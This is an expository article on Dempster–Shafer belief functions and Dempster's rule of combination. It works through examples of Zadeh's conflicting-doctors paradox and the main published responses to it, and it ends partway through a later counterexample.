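# Dempster–Shafer Evidence Combination and Zadeh's Paradox of Conflicting Sources

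## Belief functions and Dempster's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for representing uncertain evidence and combining evidence from several sources. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. It addresses problems like that of a doctor who has a scan, a blood test and the patient's own account of the pain. Each source is imperfect, and sometimes they point to different diseases. The doctor still needs one overall judgement, which should reflect how far each source deserves trust and how much remains unknown.

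The usual tool for this job is Bayes's rule, which takes a starting probability for each possible answer and the probability of the evidence under each answer, and returns revised probabilities. When long records supply those numbers, there is little reason to use anything else. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer argues that people often cannot construct convincing probabilities for the question itself, even when they have a fair idea of how far to trust a source. He does not argue that belief functions are better than probabilities when such records are available.

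### Masses, belief and plausibility

A belief-function analysis starts with a list of possible answers, called the frame of discernment, or frame, and written Θ. The answers must exclude one another, and the analyst assumes that one of them is true. Suppose a pump has stopped and the fault lies in the motor, the seal or the wiring. Then Θ = {motor, seal, wiring}.

A mechanic tries to start the pump and hears grinding. Grinding suggests a mechanical fault, so the motor or the seal. It sounds a little more like a motor, and there is some chance that the noise came from another machine altogether. The mechanic can express all this with a mass function, which assigns numbers summing to 1 to sets of answers:

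- m({motor}) = 0.3
- m({motor, seal}) = 0.6
- m(Θ) = 0.1

Each number measures support for its set as a whole, not for any smaller set within it. The mechanic has no grounds for splitting the 0.6 on {motor, seal} into 0.3 for the motor and 0.3 for the seal. Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, describes assigning these numbers as committing parts of one's belief to various propositions, without having to commit any part more specifically than the evidence warrants.

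Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a hypothesis A, written Bel(A), is the total mass on non-empty sets that lie wholly inside A. The plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A. So belief counts the support that commits to A, and plausibility counts the support that does not rule A out. For the pump they come to this:

| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility |
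|---|---|---|
| motor | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| seal | 0 | 0.7 |
| wiring | 0 | 0.1 |
| motor or seal | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| motor or wiring | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| seal or wiring | 0 | 0.7 |

No mass is assigned to the seal alone, so its belief is 0. Only the 0.3 assigned to the motor alone counts against the seal, so its plausibility is 0.7. In general, Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), provided that no mass is assigned to the empty set. Beliefs do not add up as probabilities do. The motor has a belief of 0.3 and the seal 0, but "motor or seal" has 0.9. Belief and plausibility coincide only when every mass is assigned to a single answer, and they then form an ordinary probability distribution, as Pichon (2025) points out in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*.

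### Ignorance and a uniform probability

Before hearing anything, the mechanic should assign the whole mass of 1 to Θ. Every hypothesis other than Θ then has belief 0 and plausibility 1, which represents total ignorance.

Someone working with probabilities might instead give each fault one third. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, consider giving 0.25 to each of four possible diagnoses for a patient with jaundice, and object that this implies more information than anyone has. One third each would be right for a workshop whose records showed the three faults to be equally common, but it is odd to use the same numbers for a workshop with no records. The uniform distribution also depends on how the faults are listed. Splitting "wiring" into "plug" and "cable" and spreading the probability evenly again raises the probability of an electrical fault from one third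 to one half, although nobody has learned anything about the pump. Putting all the mass on the whole frame avoids this problem, because the electrical fault keeps its belief of 0 and its plausibility of 1.

Bayesians have a partial reply. A person with no records will revise the one third quickly after seeing a few more broken pumps, while a person with long records will hardly change it. A fuller probability model therefore distinguishes the two people, although the three numbers alone do not.

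Partial ignorance is more common. Shafer wanted to know which part of his house in Kansas was the oldest, and an elderly neighbour told him, hesitantly, that it had been the office of a small quarry. Shafer committed 0.2 of his belief to the report and none to its denial, because he doubted the man's memory but had no evidence that he was wrong. In ordinary probability, assigning 0.2 to the report would have meant assigning 0.8 to its denial.

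### Two witnesses

Dempster's rule is easiest to follow with witnesses who are only partly reliable. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that his friend Betty, whom he considers reliable with probability 0.9, tells him a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but if she is unreliable, her statement carries no information. Her testimony therefore puts mass 0.9 on "fell" and 0.1 on the whole frame. No mass goes to "did not fall", because what Betty says may be true even if she is unreliable.

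Suppose two witnesses testify about a claim A. The first is reliable with probability 0.8 and the second, independently, with probability 0.6. There are four cases, and multiplying the probabilities for the two witnesses gives the probability of each case. The last two columns show what follows about A in each case, first when both witnesses speak for A and then when the second speaks against it.

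| First witness | Second witness | Product | Both speak for A | Second speaks against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable, 0.8 | reliable, 0.6 | 0.48 | A | impossible |
| reliable, 0.8 | unreliable, 0.4 | 0.32 | A | A |
| unreliable, 0.2 | reliable, 0.6 | 0.12 | A | not A |
| unreliable, 0.2 | unreliable, 0.4 | 0.08 | nothing | nothing |

When both sources report A, A follows unless both are unreliable. So Bel(A) = 0.48 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 stays on the whole frame. Two partly reliable sources that agree on A support it more than either does alone.

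When they contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, and the first row drops out. Its product, 0.48, is the conflict, written K. The other three products sum to 0.52, and dividing each by 0.52 makes them sum to 1 again:

- A: 0.32 / 0.52 ≈ 0.615
- not A: 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.231
- uncommitted: 0.08 / 0.52 ≈ 0.154

The division by 1 − K is called normalization, and it also revises the witnesses' reliabilities. The probability that the first witness is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.615, because the only surviving case in which she is reliable is the one that supports A. The probability for the second, weaker witness falls proportionally more, from 0.6 to 0.231.

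Shafer works the same calculation for two witnesses with reliabilities of 0.9 each, where Betty says that the limb fell and Sally says that it did not. The conflict is 0.81. This leaves 0.09 for each side and 0.01 for neither, which normalization turns into 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. The uncommitted share, about 5 per cent, may seem small given that two trusted people have contradicted each other. It is small because the calculation keeps the starting reliabilities fixed, and under those it is far more likely that one witness failed than that both did. Dempster's rule does not lower the 0.9s in response to the conflict, as a person might.

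### The rule in general

Nothing in the procedure requires witnesses or yes-or-no questions. Given two mass functions m₁ and m₂ on the same frame, multiply every mass in the first by every mass in the second and give the product to the overlap of the two sets. Add up the products whose sets do not overlap to get K, drop them, and divide the rest by 1 − K. In symbols, for every non-empty set A:

m(A) = [ Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A ] / (1 − K)

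K = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅

If K = 1, nothing survives to rescale and the rule has no result.

Dempster's rule also combines evidence for sets with several members. Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundiced patient may have hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One finding supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} to degree 0.6. A second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and so supports {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} to that degree. Cirrhosis is the only diagnosis in both sets, so it receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, although neither finding supports cirrhosis specifically. The findings do not conflict, and the other products are 0.18 for {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.28 for {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} and 0.12 for the whole frame.

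A third finding then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. This conflicts with the 0.42 on cirrhosis (product 0.336) and the 0.28 on the three non-hepatitis diagnoses (product 0.224), so K = 0.56. The mass on hepatitis is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.24, which becomes 0.545 after dividing by 0.44. The mass on cirrhosis is 0.084 / 0.44, or 0.191, and the remaining mass, about 0.26, stays on larger sets. Hepatitis is now the best-supported single diagnosis, but its support is well below the 0.8 that the third finding alone would have given it.

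Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the findings are combined in. Gordon and Shortliffe consider this property important because a diagnosis should not depend on which test came back first. Combining a mass function with a source that puts all its mass on Θ leaves it unchanged. If one mass function is an ordinary probability distribution and the other puts mass 1 on a single set, Dempster's rule gives the same numbers as Bayesian conditioning on that set.

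### The randomly coded message

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from different sources and normalizes the result. Shafer's 1976 book, as Gordon and Shortliffe quote it, offered "no conclusive a priori argument" for the rule. He later described an imaginary situation in which the rule plainly holds, which doesn't prove the rule but gives people something useful to compare with their own evidence.

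In the story, Betty knows the true answer to a question. She picks a set of answers, narrow or wide, that contains it and gives the set to Sally. Sally draws a code at random and uses it to send the set. The receiver knows the possible codes and their probabilities, but not which one Sally drew, so he decodes the message with every code. Each code yields a set of answers, and the code's probability becomes mass on that set.

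Pichon gives a small example from K. B. Laskey. A spy is sent to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She reports in one of two codes, using the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Her superiors receive the word BANANA, which in the first code means that she could not tell and in the second means that there will be no attack. They should therefore put mass 2/3 on {no} and 1/3 on {yes, no}.

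In this picture, normalization rules out codes that Sally cannot have used. If a code turns the text into nonsense, the receiver strikes it out and rescales the chances of the others. With two messages in independently drawn codes, he tries every pair of codes. The chance of a pair is the product of the two codes' chances, and its meaning is the overlap of the two decoded sets. Both of Sally's original sets contained the truth, so she cannot have drawn a pair whose decoded sets don't overlap. Striking out such pairs and rescaling the chances of the rest gives Dempster's rule.

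On this reading, Bel(A) is the chance that the message, correctly decoded, implies A, which Shafer insists is different from the chance that A is true. People like Betty have been right nine times in ten on many subjects, but none of them had ever told Shafer about a tree on his car, so the 0.9 is based on how often such witnesses are reliable, not on how often trees fall on cars.

Many other researchers interpret the numbers differently, for instance as lower bounds on an unknown probability. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations of belief functions and complains that the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" hides their differences. He blames this for most of the confusion and errors in the literature.

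### When the rule applies

The coded message makes it fairly clear what has to be true of real evidence before anyone multiplies masses.

The bodies of evidence must be distinct, meaning that their uncertainties are independent. Whatever might make one source fail should have no bearing on whether the other has failed. Otherwise, the rule can count the same evidence twice and overstate the belief. For example, if one witness of reliability 0.8 is treated as two people, the belief rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

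In Shafer's own, less blatant example, Betty and Sally each report hearing a burglar in his house, but a dog could have fooled them both. He cannot combine their reports directly, however honest they are, because they share that uncertainty. He can instead add the dog to the frame and treat the evidence about it as a separate item. Suppose each woman is reliable to degree 0.9 in reporting that something was moving about, either a burglar or a dog, and other evidence supports the absence of a dog to degree 0.8. The belief in a burglar is then 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, whereas combining the reports directly would have given 0.99.

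Distinctness depends partly on the frame, and recognising it takes judgement. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, replies that Bayesians also have to judge independence before they can use that machinery. This seems right, but it doesn't make distinctness any easier to judge for users of Dempster's rule.

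The sources must also be reliable, which Pichon takes to mean that if the receiver knew which codes the senders had used, he could be certain that the truth lay in the overlap of the decoded sets. Each mass function must therefore already include all the doubt that its source deserves. A witness who might be useless can still be included if her mass function assigns the right share to Θ, but one who might be actively deceptive needs a different model.

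Combination can also go wrong in a subtler way, which Shafer illustrates with an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will die, each with probability one third. Art persuades the guard to name a prisoner who will go free, on the understanding that the guard will not reveal Art's own fate, and the guard names Carl. Combining the one-third probabilities with mass 1 on {Art, Bob} gives Art and Bob a probability of one half each. But if the guard tosses a fair coin to choose between Bob and Carl whenever Art is the one to die, the correct probabilities are one third for Art and two thirds for Bob. The combination is illegitimate, even though the guard told the truth, because he knew who would die and was always going to leave Art in the set. Shafer excludes such cases in the coded-message story by assuming that Betty chooses her set without knowing the codes.

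Finally, the frame must be complete. Dempster's rule assigns no mass to the empty set because one of the listed answers is assumed to be true. Suppose a blocked inlet stopped the pump, but nobody listed that cause. A report that the motor failed will then conflict with a report that the wiring failed, and normalization will divide all the remaining mass among sets of wrong answers. The belief-function theorist Philippe Smets preferred to leave mass on the empty set. Pichon treats the amount of this mass as a measure of how badly the modelling assumptions have failed, but the amount alone does not identify which assumption failed.

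### Origins

The arithmetic is much older than the theory. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, credits the simplest version to George Hooper, an English clergyman, in the 1680s. In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, which the Royal Society printed anonymously in 1699, Hooper takes two witnesses who each give five sixths of certainty. The first leaves one sixth missing, the second supplies five sixths of that, and together they give 35/36. A third such witness brings the total to 215/216. Jakob Bernoulli (1713) and Johann Heinrich Lambert (1764) used similar rules, and Gordon and Shortliffe find Dempster's rule for two-answer questions in Lambert's work.

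Dempster was a statistician who wanted to draw conclusions about an unknown quantity from data without first assuming probabilities for it, as R. A. Fisher had tried to do before him. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) describes a mapping that sends each outcome of a chance process to a set of possible answers, whereas an ordinary random variable sends it to only one. Such a mapping turns the probabilities of the outcomes into lower and upper probabilities for the answers. The paper also gives a rule for combining sources. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval* (1968) applies Dempster's idea to estimating the chance of success in repeated trials.

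Shafer began studying these papers in the summer of 1971 and soon cared more about the calculus than about its statistical use. He thought it could also apply to evidence such as testimony or marks on a floor. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which engineers could read without advanced mathematics. Few people used it for some years. In August 1981, three papers at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vancouver recommended the theory for reasoning under uncertainty, and Jeff Barnett, who wrote one of them, named it Dempster–Shafer. Gordon and Shortliffe soon proposed it for MYCIN, a Stanford program that identified infections. By then Lotfi Zadeh, whom Shafer had met at a Stanford seminar, had already produced the example that has been a problem for the theory ever since.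 In it, the rule combines two sharply conflicting sources and assigns certainty to a hypothesis that both considered very unlikely.

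## Zadeh's example and the dispute over what it shows

Lotfi Zadeh raised the problem in a 1979 memorandum on the validity of Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first is almost sure it is meningitis, the second is almost sure it is concussion, and both think a tumour very unlikely. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into the conclusion that the patient certainly has a tumour.

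Both sides of the dispute accept the arithmetic. Some researchers decided that the rule was wrong and began developing replacements. Others think the rule is right and the problem is in the doctors' numbers or in Zadeh's assumptions about the doctors.

### The calculation

The frame is Θ = {meningitis, concussion, tumour}. The first doctor puts mass 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on tumour. Neither puts any mass on a larger set, so both opinions are ordinary probability distributions. Multiplying them gives four products:

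| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, no overlap | 0.0099, no overlap |
| First doctor: tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, no overlap | 0.0001, tumour |

Three of the products pair mutually exclusive diseases, and they sum to K = 0.9999. The rule drops them and divides the remaining product, 0.0001, by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so the tumour gets mass 1. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025), which works through the same numbers, calls this result dictatorial because a trivial amount of agreement becomes complete certainty.

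The result does not depend on the figure of 0.01. If the first doctor gives the tumour a mass of a and the second gives it b, the only product that does not count towards the conflict K is ab. Since 1 − K is therefore also ab, the tumour's combined mass is ab/ab = 1 for any positive a and b. The next table varies the mass that both doctors give to the tumour, with the rest going to each doctor's preferred diagnosis.

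| Mass each doctor gives to tumour | K | Combined mass on tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999999999 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no result |

The combined mass function is the same in the first row, where both doctors are nearly sure of a tumour, and in the fifth, where both consider it a one-in-a-million possibility.

More opinions do not help either. Suppose a third doctor agrees with the first, giving meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The first two opinions have already combined to put mass 1 on the tumour, so the only product that survives is 1 × 0.01, which normalization turns back into 1. A hundred more doctors who favoured meningitis in the same proportions would not change this result, because the second doctor gave meningitis no mass and every product that involves meningitis therefore conflicts with that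 doctor's opinion.

### Replacing the zeros

Now let each doctor give a little mass to the disease that the other favours. The first doctor's masses become 0.98 for meningitis, 0.01 for concussion and 0.01 for tumour. The second doctor's become 0.98 for concussion, 0.01 for meningitis and 0.01 for tumour. Three products survive:

- meningitis: 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098
- concussion: 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098
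- tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The products for the three diagnoses sum to 0.0197, so K = 0.9803. After normalization, meningitis and concussion have about 0.497 each and the tumour has about 0.005. Most people would expect something like this from two equally good doctors who disagree. A third doctor who shares the first one's opinion now breaks the tie, raising meningitis to 0.990 and lowering concussion to 0.010.

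The conflict has hardly changed, at 0.98 instead of 0.9999. Each doctor has moved only one hundredth of the total mass, yet the tumour has gone from certain to very unlikely. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, pointed out early on that Dempster's rule can give very different results depending on whether a value is zero or very small.

The table below shows how small the value can be before the tumour dominates the combined result again. Each doctor still assigns 0.01 to the tumour and the amount in the first column to the other doctor's diagnosis.

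| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | Tumour | Meningitis and concussion, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| 0.0001 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| 0.00001 | 0.835 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule weighs unlikely explanations against one another. If the patient has a tumour, both doctors gave the correct diagnosis a probability of only 1 per cent, and the product is 1 in 10,000. If the patient has meningitis, the first doctor was right and the second nearly ruled out the correct diagnosis. Tumour receives more support than meningitis once the second doctor gives meningitis a probability below about 1 in 10,000. This comparison is not irrational, because when two people have each excluded something with extreme confidence and good reason, the remaining possibility deserves serious consideration, however little anyone expected it.

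But a doctor would need to tell 0.001 from 0.00001, and few people can do that when giving an opinion about a patient. Someone who writes 0 may well mean "not worth mentioning". Yet the combined result for the tumour is 0.048 if the doctors write 0.001, 0.835 if they write 0.00001, and 1 if they write 0. No defence of Dempster's rule has answered this practical objection, although it applies to any method that multiplies probabilities, including Bayes's rule.

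### What normalization hides

Zadeh blamed normalization and explained why with an example about a submarine in his review of Shafer's book for the Fall 1984 issue of *AI Magazine*. A defence minister suspects that a foreign submarine is hiding in the country's waters and asks a group of experts where it might be. Some name an area, and the others say there is no submarine. To find out whether it is in a particular bay, the minister counts the experts whose answers place it there.

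Suppose eight of ten experts say there is no submarine and two say it is in the bay. The share of experts who place it in the bay is 0.2, but it rises to 1 if the minister disregards the other eight. Zadeh compared normalization to disregarding the eight, and objected that it suppresses an important part of what the experts said.

This is correct as a complaint about lost information. Anyone who receives only the combined mass function cannot tell whether the two doctors agreed that the patient had a tumour or disagreed about almost everything. The obvious remedy is to report K alongside the result, which takes no extra work.

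The analogy is less convincing as an argument that the tumour is the wrong answer, because the minister ignores the testimony of eight experts, while Dempster's rule keeps both doctors' testimony and discards pairs of statements that cannot both be true. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the doctors' statements must both be true.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes this condition explicit with a simulation of two contradictory sources, similar to the earlier case of two witnesses who disagree. The simulation discards every draw in which both sources have decisive evidence and draws again. When the sources' probabilities of having decisive evidence were 0.8 and 0.3, the claim was definitely true in 73.59 per cent of the retained draws, against a belief of 0.7368 from Dempster's rule. The paper restricts the model to sources that cannot both have decisive evidence,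 and connects Zadeh's criticism with the small number of draws retained when both probabilities are high. A similar simulation of Zadeh's doctors would keep about one draw in 10,000. The calculation would still be valid under its assumptions, but having to discard so many draws might be a reason to doubt them.

### Whether the evidence can be combined at all

By 1986 Zadeh was arguing that some bodies of evidence should not be combined at all. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) treats the theory as looking things up in a database. A company might have a table of five employees whose ages it knows only roughly. Two are listed as "20 to 22", and the other three as "22 to 26", "28 to 30" and "30 to 35". Summarizing the ages gives a mass function, with 2/5 on the first range and 1/5 on each of the others. The belief that an employee is under 27 is the share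 of rows whose range lies wholly below 27, which is 3/5.

A second source of information about ages would be a second column in the same table. If an employee's two entries don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. On this basis, Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treat two mass functions as combinable only if some table could have them as its two columns and contain overlapping entries in every row.

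Zadeh's doctors do not meet this condition. In a table of 100 patients, the first column would have to contain "meningitis" in 99 rows, but the second column never contains it, so all 99 rows would contain a contradiction. On this view, Dempster's rule should not have given an answer.

The condition is strict enough to exclude cases without zeros as well. Zadeh and Ralescu give an example in which one source puts 2/3 on a set A₁ and 1/3 on a set A₂ that does not overlap it, and the other source reverses these weights. In a table of three rows with one column per source, A₁ appears twice in the first column and once in the second, so at least one row must pair A₁ with A₂, which is a contradiction. Two ordinary probability distributions can meet the condition only if they are identical, because two single answers overlap only when they are the same.

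It would also prevent anyone from combining two contradictory witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, which a useful theory of evidence should be able to do. Eighty per cent of the rows would have to read "A" in one column and 60 per cent "not A" in the other, so some rows would have to contain both.

John Yen thought the difficulty came from requiring both sources to describe the same rows. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1987), he makes each mass function conditional on its source. One source can give ages only for people in the accounting department, and the other only for people in California. People in only one group have an entry in one column and a blank in the other. Combining the sources gives the ages of accountants in California, who may be a small and untypical group.

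In Zadeh's example, each doctor may have noticed a different finding. Of 100 patients with the first finding, 99 might have meningitis and 1 a tumour. Of 100 patients with the second, 99 might have concussion and 1 a tumour. If the patient with the tumour is the same person in both groups, there are 199 patients altogether, and no patient's record contains a contradiction. The patient both doctors examined has both findings, so this must be the one with the tumour.

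Yen proves that such a table exists whenever at least one set in the first mass function overlaps at least one set in the second, which is also the condition for Dempster's rule to give a result. If no sets overlap, the two pieces of evidence cannot occur together and should not be combined.

This answers Zadeh's argument that the evidence cannot be combined, but a table's existence does not prove that Dempster's rule gives the right numbers. Many tables may fit the same two mass functions, and choosing among them requires another assumption, such as conditional independence. Yen leaves that question to other work.

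With Zadeh's exact numbers, the tumour diagnosis follows from ordinary probability theory, whether or not the findings are independent. If nobody with the first finding has concussion and nobody with the second has meningitis, then everyone with both findings has a tumour, provided that such people exist and that the three diseases are the only possibilities.

### The case for the surprising answer

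The same reasoning works with Bayes's rule. Suppose a patient has two findings. The first occurs in 99 per cent of patients with meningitis, 1 per cent of those with a tumour and none of those with concussion. The second occurs in 99 per cent of patients with concussion, 1 per cent of those with a tumour and none of those with meningitis. For simplicity, assume the findings are independent given the disease.

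| Disease | Chance of first finding | Chance of second finding | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Bayes's rule multiplies each product by the starting probability of the disease and rescales the results. The tumour gets probability 1, even if it started at one in a million. Tumours rarely produce either finding, but no other disease on the list can produce both. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, prove more generally that Bayes's rule and Dempster's rule are equivalent when all the mass is on single answers, the first input is the starting probabilities, and the later inputs are rescaled likelihoods.

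A critic who finds the tumour diagnosis absurd in Zadeh's example should therefore find it absurd here too, but hardly anyone does. The two cases feel different because a doctor who gives concussion no probability might be mistaken, whereas the laboratory finding is known never to occur in concussion. Most people who read Zadeh's example do not take the zeros literally because they sensibly assume that one of the doctors has made a mistake, but this assumption adds information that the two mass functions do not contain.

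Belief functions can express that information. As with the seal in the broken pump, a mass of zero on a single answer does not rule the answer out. Zadeh's first doctor rules out concussion by putting no mass on any set that contains it, which makes its plausibility 0. A doctor who only means that there is no evidence for concussion should leave some mass on the whole frame.

Suppose that each doctor assigns 0.9 to their preferred diagnosis, 0.01 to tumour and 0.09 to Θ. Before normalization, the combined masses are 0.081 for meningitis, 0.081 for concussion, 0.0019 for tumour and 0.0081 for Θ, with K = 0.828. After normalization, meningitis and concussion have 0.471 each, tumour has 0.011 and 0.047 remains uncommitted.

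Shafer replied to Zadeh in a University of Kansas working paper, *Belief Functions and Possibility Measures* (1984). Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, considers that reply convincing, and gives a justification of the rule that helps to show what a critic has to deny. Wilson asks what probability to give each pair of underlying possibilities, one from each source, and sets four conditions:

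- A pair whose sets do not overlap has probability zero.
- Anything that one source gives probability zero still has probability zero after combination.
- Ruling out one of a source's possibilities gives the same result before combination as after it.
- Adding certain evidence that does not conflict with a source leaves that source's probabilities unchanged.

Dempster's rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. In Zadeh's example, the first condition alone determines the result. Three of the four pairs of diagnoses are contradictory, so the remaining pair, tumour with tumour, must take all the probability. The third condition is the most debatable, and Wilson admits being unsure when it should hold, but the result here doesn't depend on it. A critic who wants a different answer has to reject the requirement that both doctors' reports be true together.

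Wilson's support for the rule has limits. He had argued elsewhere that it is unreasonable for at least some mass functions that assign all their mass to single answers, the kind both of Zadeh's doctors supply. Smets was also cautious. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a critic of the theory, was pleased that Smets agreed with him, and his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* (1992) quotes Smets as writing that to use Dempster's rule blindly "can be very dangerous indeed".

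### Changing the model of the doctors

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation. In his view, someone who doesn't believe that both doctors are right should not combine the doctors' opinions using a calculation that assumes they are.

A different model represents the example as a network of three variables: the first doctor's diagnosis, the second doctor's diagnosis and the patient's disease. The first diagnosis can be meningitis or tumour, because the first doctor never mentions concussion. The second can be concussion or tumour, and the disease can be any of the three. In this model, the disease must match at least one of the diagnoses, but one doctor may be wrong.

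Dempster's rule then combines the two opinions with this connecting rule. No product conflicts, because every pair of diagnoses allows at least one disease:

| First diagnosis | Second diagnosis | Patient's disease | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis | concussion | meningitis or concussion | 0.9801 |
| meningitis | tumour | meningitis or tumour | 0.0099 |
| tumour | concussion | concussion or tumour | 0.0099 |
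| tumour | tumour | tumour | 0.0001 |

The belief in "meningitis or concussion" is 0.9801. Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumour has a plausibility of 0.0199. These values agree with most people's reaction to the story, which is that one of the doctors is probably right, nobody knows which, and a tumour is unlikely.

Another way to change the model is to allow the diseases to occur together. Zadeh assumes that the patient has exactly one of the three, but someone with meningitis could fall and hit his head. Without that assumption, "the patient has meningitis" and "the patient has concussion" no longer contradict each other. Multiplying the masses now puts 0.9801 on the patient having both meningitis and concussion, and again K = 0. The belief that the patient has a tumour, alone or with another of the diseases, is 0.0099 + 0.0099 + 0.0001 = 0.0199.

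These two models use the same opinions and the same rule, and both put 0.9801 on something reasonable. Under the first, a hospital would try to find out which doctor was right, but under the second it would treat both conditions. The two mass functions do not determine which model is correct. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the diseases can occur together and whether one of the doctors may be wrong.

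A defender of Zadeh can object that both solutions change his problem. In the original, the three diseases exclude each other by stipulation, and both doctors consider all three. The first doctor considered concussion and gave it no probability, so treating it as something this doctor never thought about changes the doctor's opinion. The connecting rule also drops the assumption that both doctors are reliable, which Dempster's rule requires. Zadeh asked what Dempster's rule produces from these inputs, and applying it to different inputs doesn't answer that question.

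This objection is correct but limited. The network supports the claim that the situation people imagine when they hear about two disagreeing doctors does not match Zadeh's premises. It does not show that Dempster's rule gives a sensible answer to the problem as Zadeh stated it. To defend that answer, one has to accept the tumour diagnosis and argue that it follows from the premises, which it does.

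Still, an analyst who switches to a new model only after seeing an embarrassing result is not really relying on the rule. The analyst should choose the model before doing the calculation. A connecting rule that requires only that at least one doctor is right has the drawback that extra opinions have little effect. If a third doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01, two doctors favour meningitis and one favours concussion. Yet the plausibility of meningitis rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999, while that of concussion stays at 0.99, and the belief in each remains 0.

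### Testing the rule on a circuit

Researchers who propose new combination rules often use Zadeh's example as a test. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) calls the output of Dempster's rule in a case of extreme conflict "unbelievable". The paper counts it as a success that its own method gives 0.4999 to each of two hypotheses, and says this conforms to actual situations. But Zadeh's patient is imaginary, so there is no actual diagnosis to check a result against, and the test measures how well a rule matches its designers' expectations.

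Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to get around this by testing the example against the physics of a circuit. They designed a circuit with three lamps, A, B and C, and two branches that could supply current to them. The first branch sent about 32.5 milliamps through lamp A and 3.6 through lamp C. The second sent the same currents through lamps B and C, respectively. Dividing each current by the branch's total gives 0.9 and 0.1, a common variant of Zadeh's numbers. They then simulated the circuit with both branches switched on.

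Lamps A and B received 32.5 milliamps each and lamp C received 6.9. These are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the total, whereas Dempster's rule assigns all the mass to C. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule does not match the way nature combines the two sources.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. Currents from two branches add up, so the shares were bound to equal the average of the two inputs. A circuit that multiplied its inputs would have favoured Dempster's rule just as automatically. All three lamps can also shine at once, while the patient in Zadeh's example has only one disease. The average is a sensible estimate of each disease's probability if exactly one doctor's opinion deserves to be followed and a fair coin decides which, but this differs from assuming that both doctors are reliable.

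### A second source with no effect

Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, offer a case that they consider more damaging than a high-conflict example, because the same strange result appears at any level of conflict. Users therefore could not prevent it by avoiding Dempster's rule when K is large.

The pump with three possible faults will serve to illustrate it. One mechanic puts 0.6 on the motor and 0.4 on {motor, seal}. A second mechanic puts some mass on {motor, seal}, some on the wiring and some on the whole frame. Here are two versions of the second mechanic's opinion, one that fits fairly well with the first mechanic's and one that does not:

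| Set | First mechanic | Second mechanic, mild disagreement | Second mechanic, sharp disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| motor | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| motor or seal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| wiring | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| whole frame | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

In the mild case, the wiring conflicts with everything the first mechanic supports, so K = 0.1. The surviving products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the motor and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for {motor, seal}. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the first mechanic's opinion. In the sharp case, K = 0.9 and the products are 0.06 and 0.04. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4 again, so the second mechanic's opinion has no effect on the normalized result in either case.

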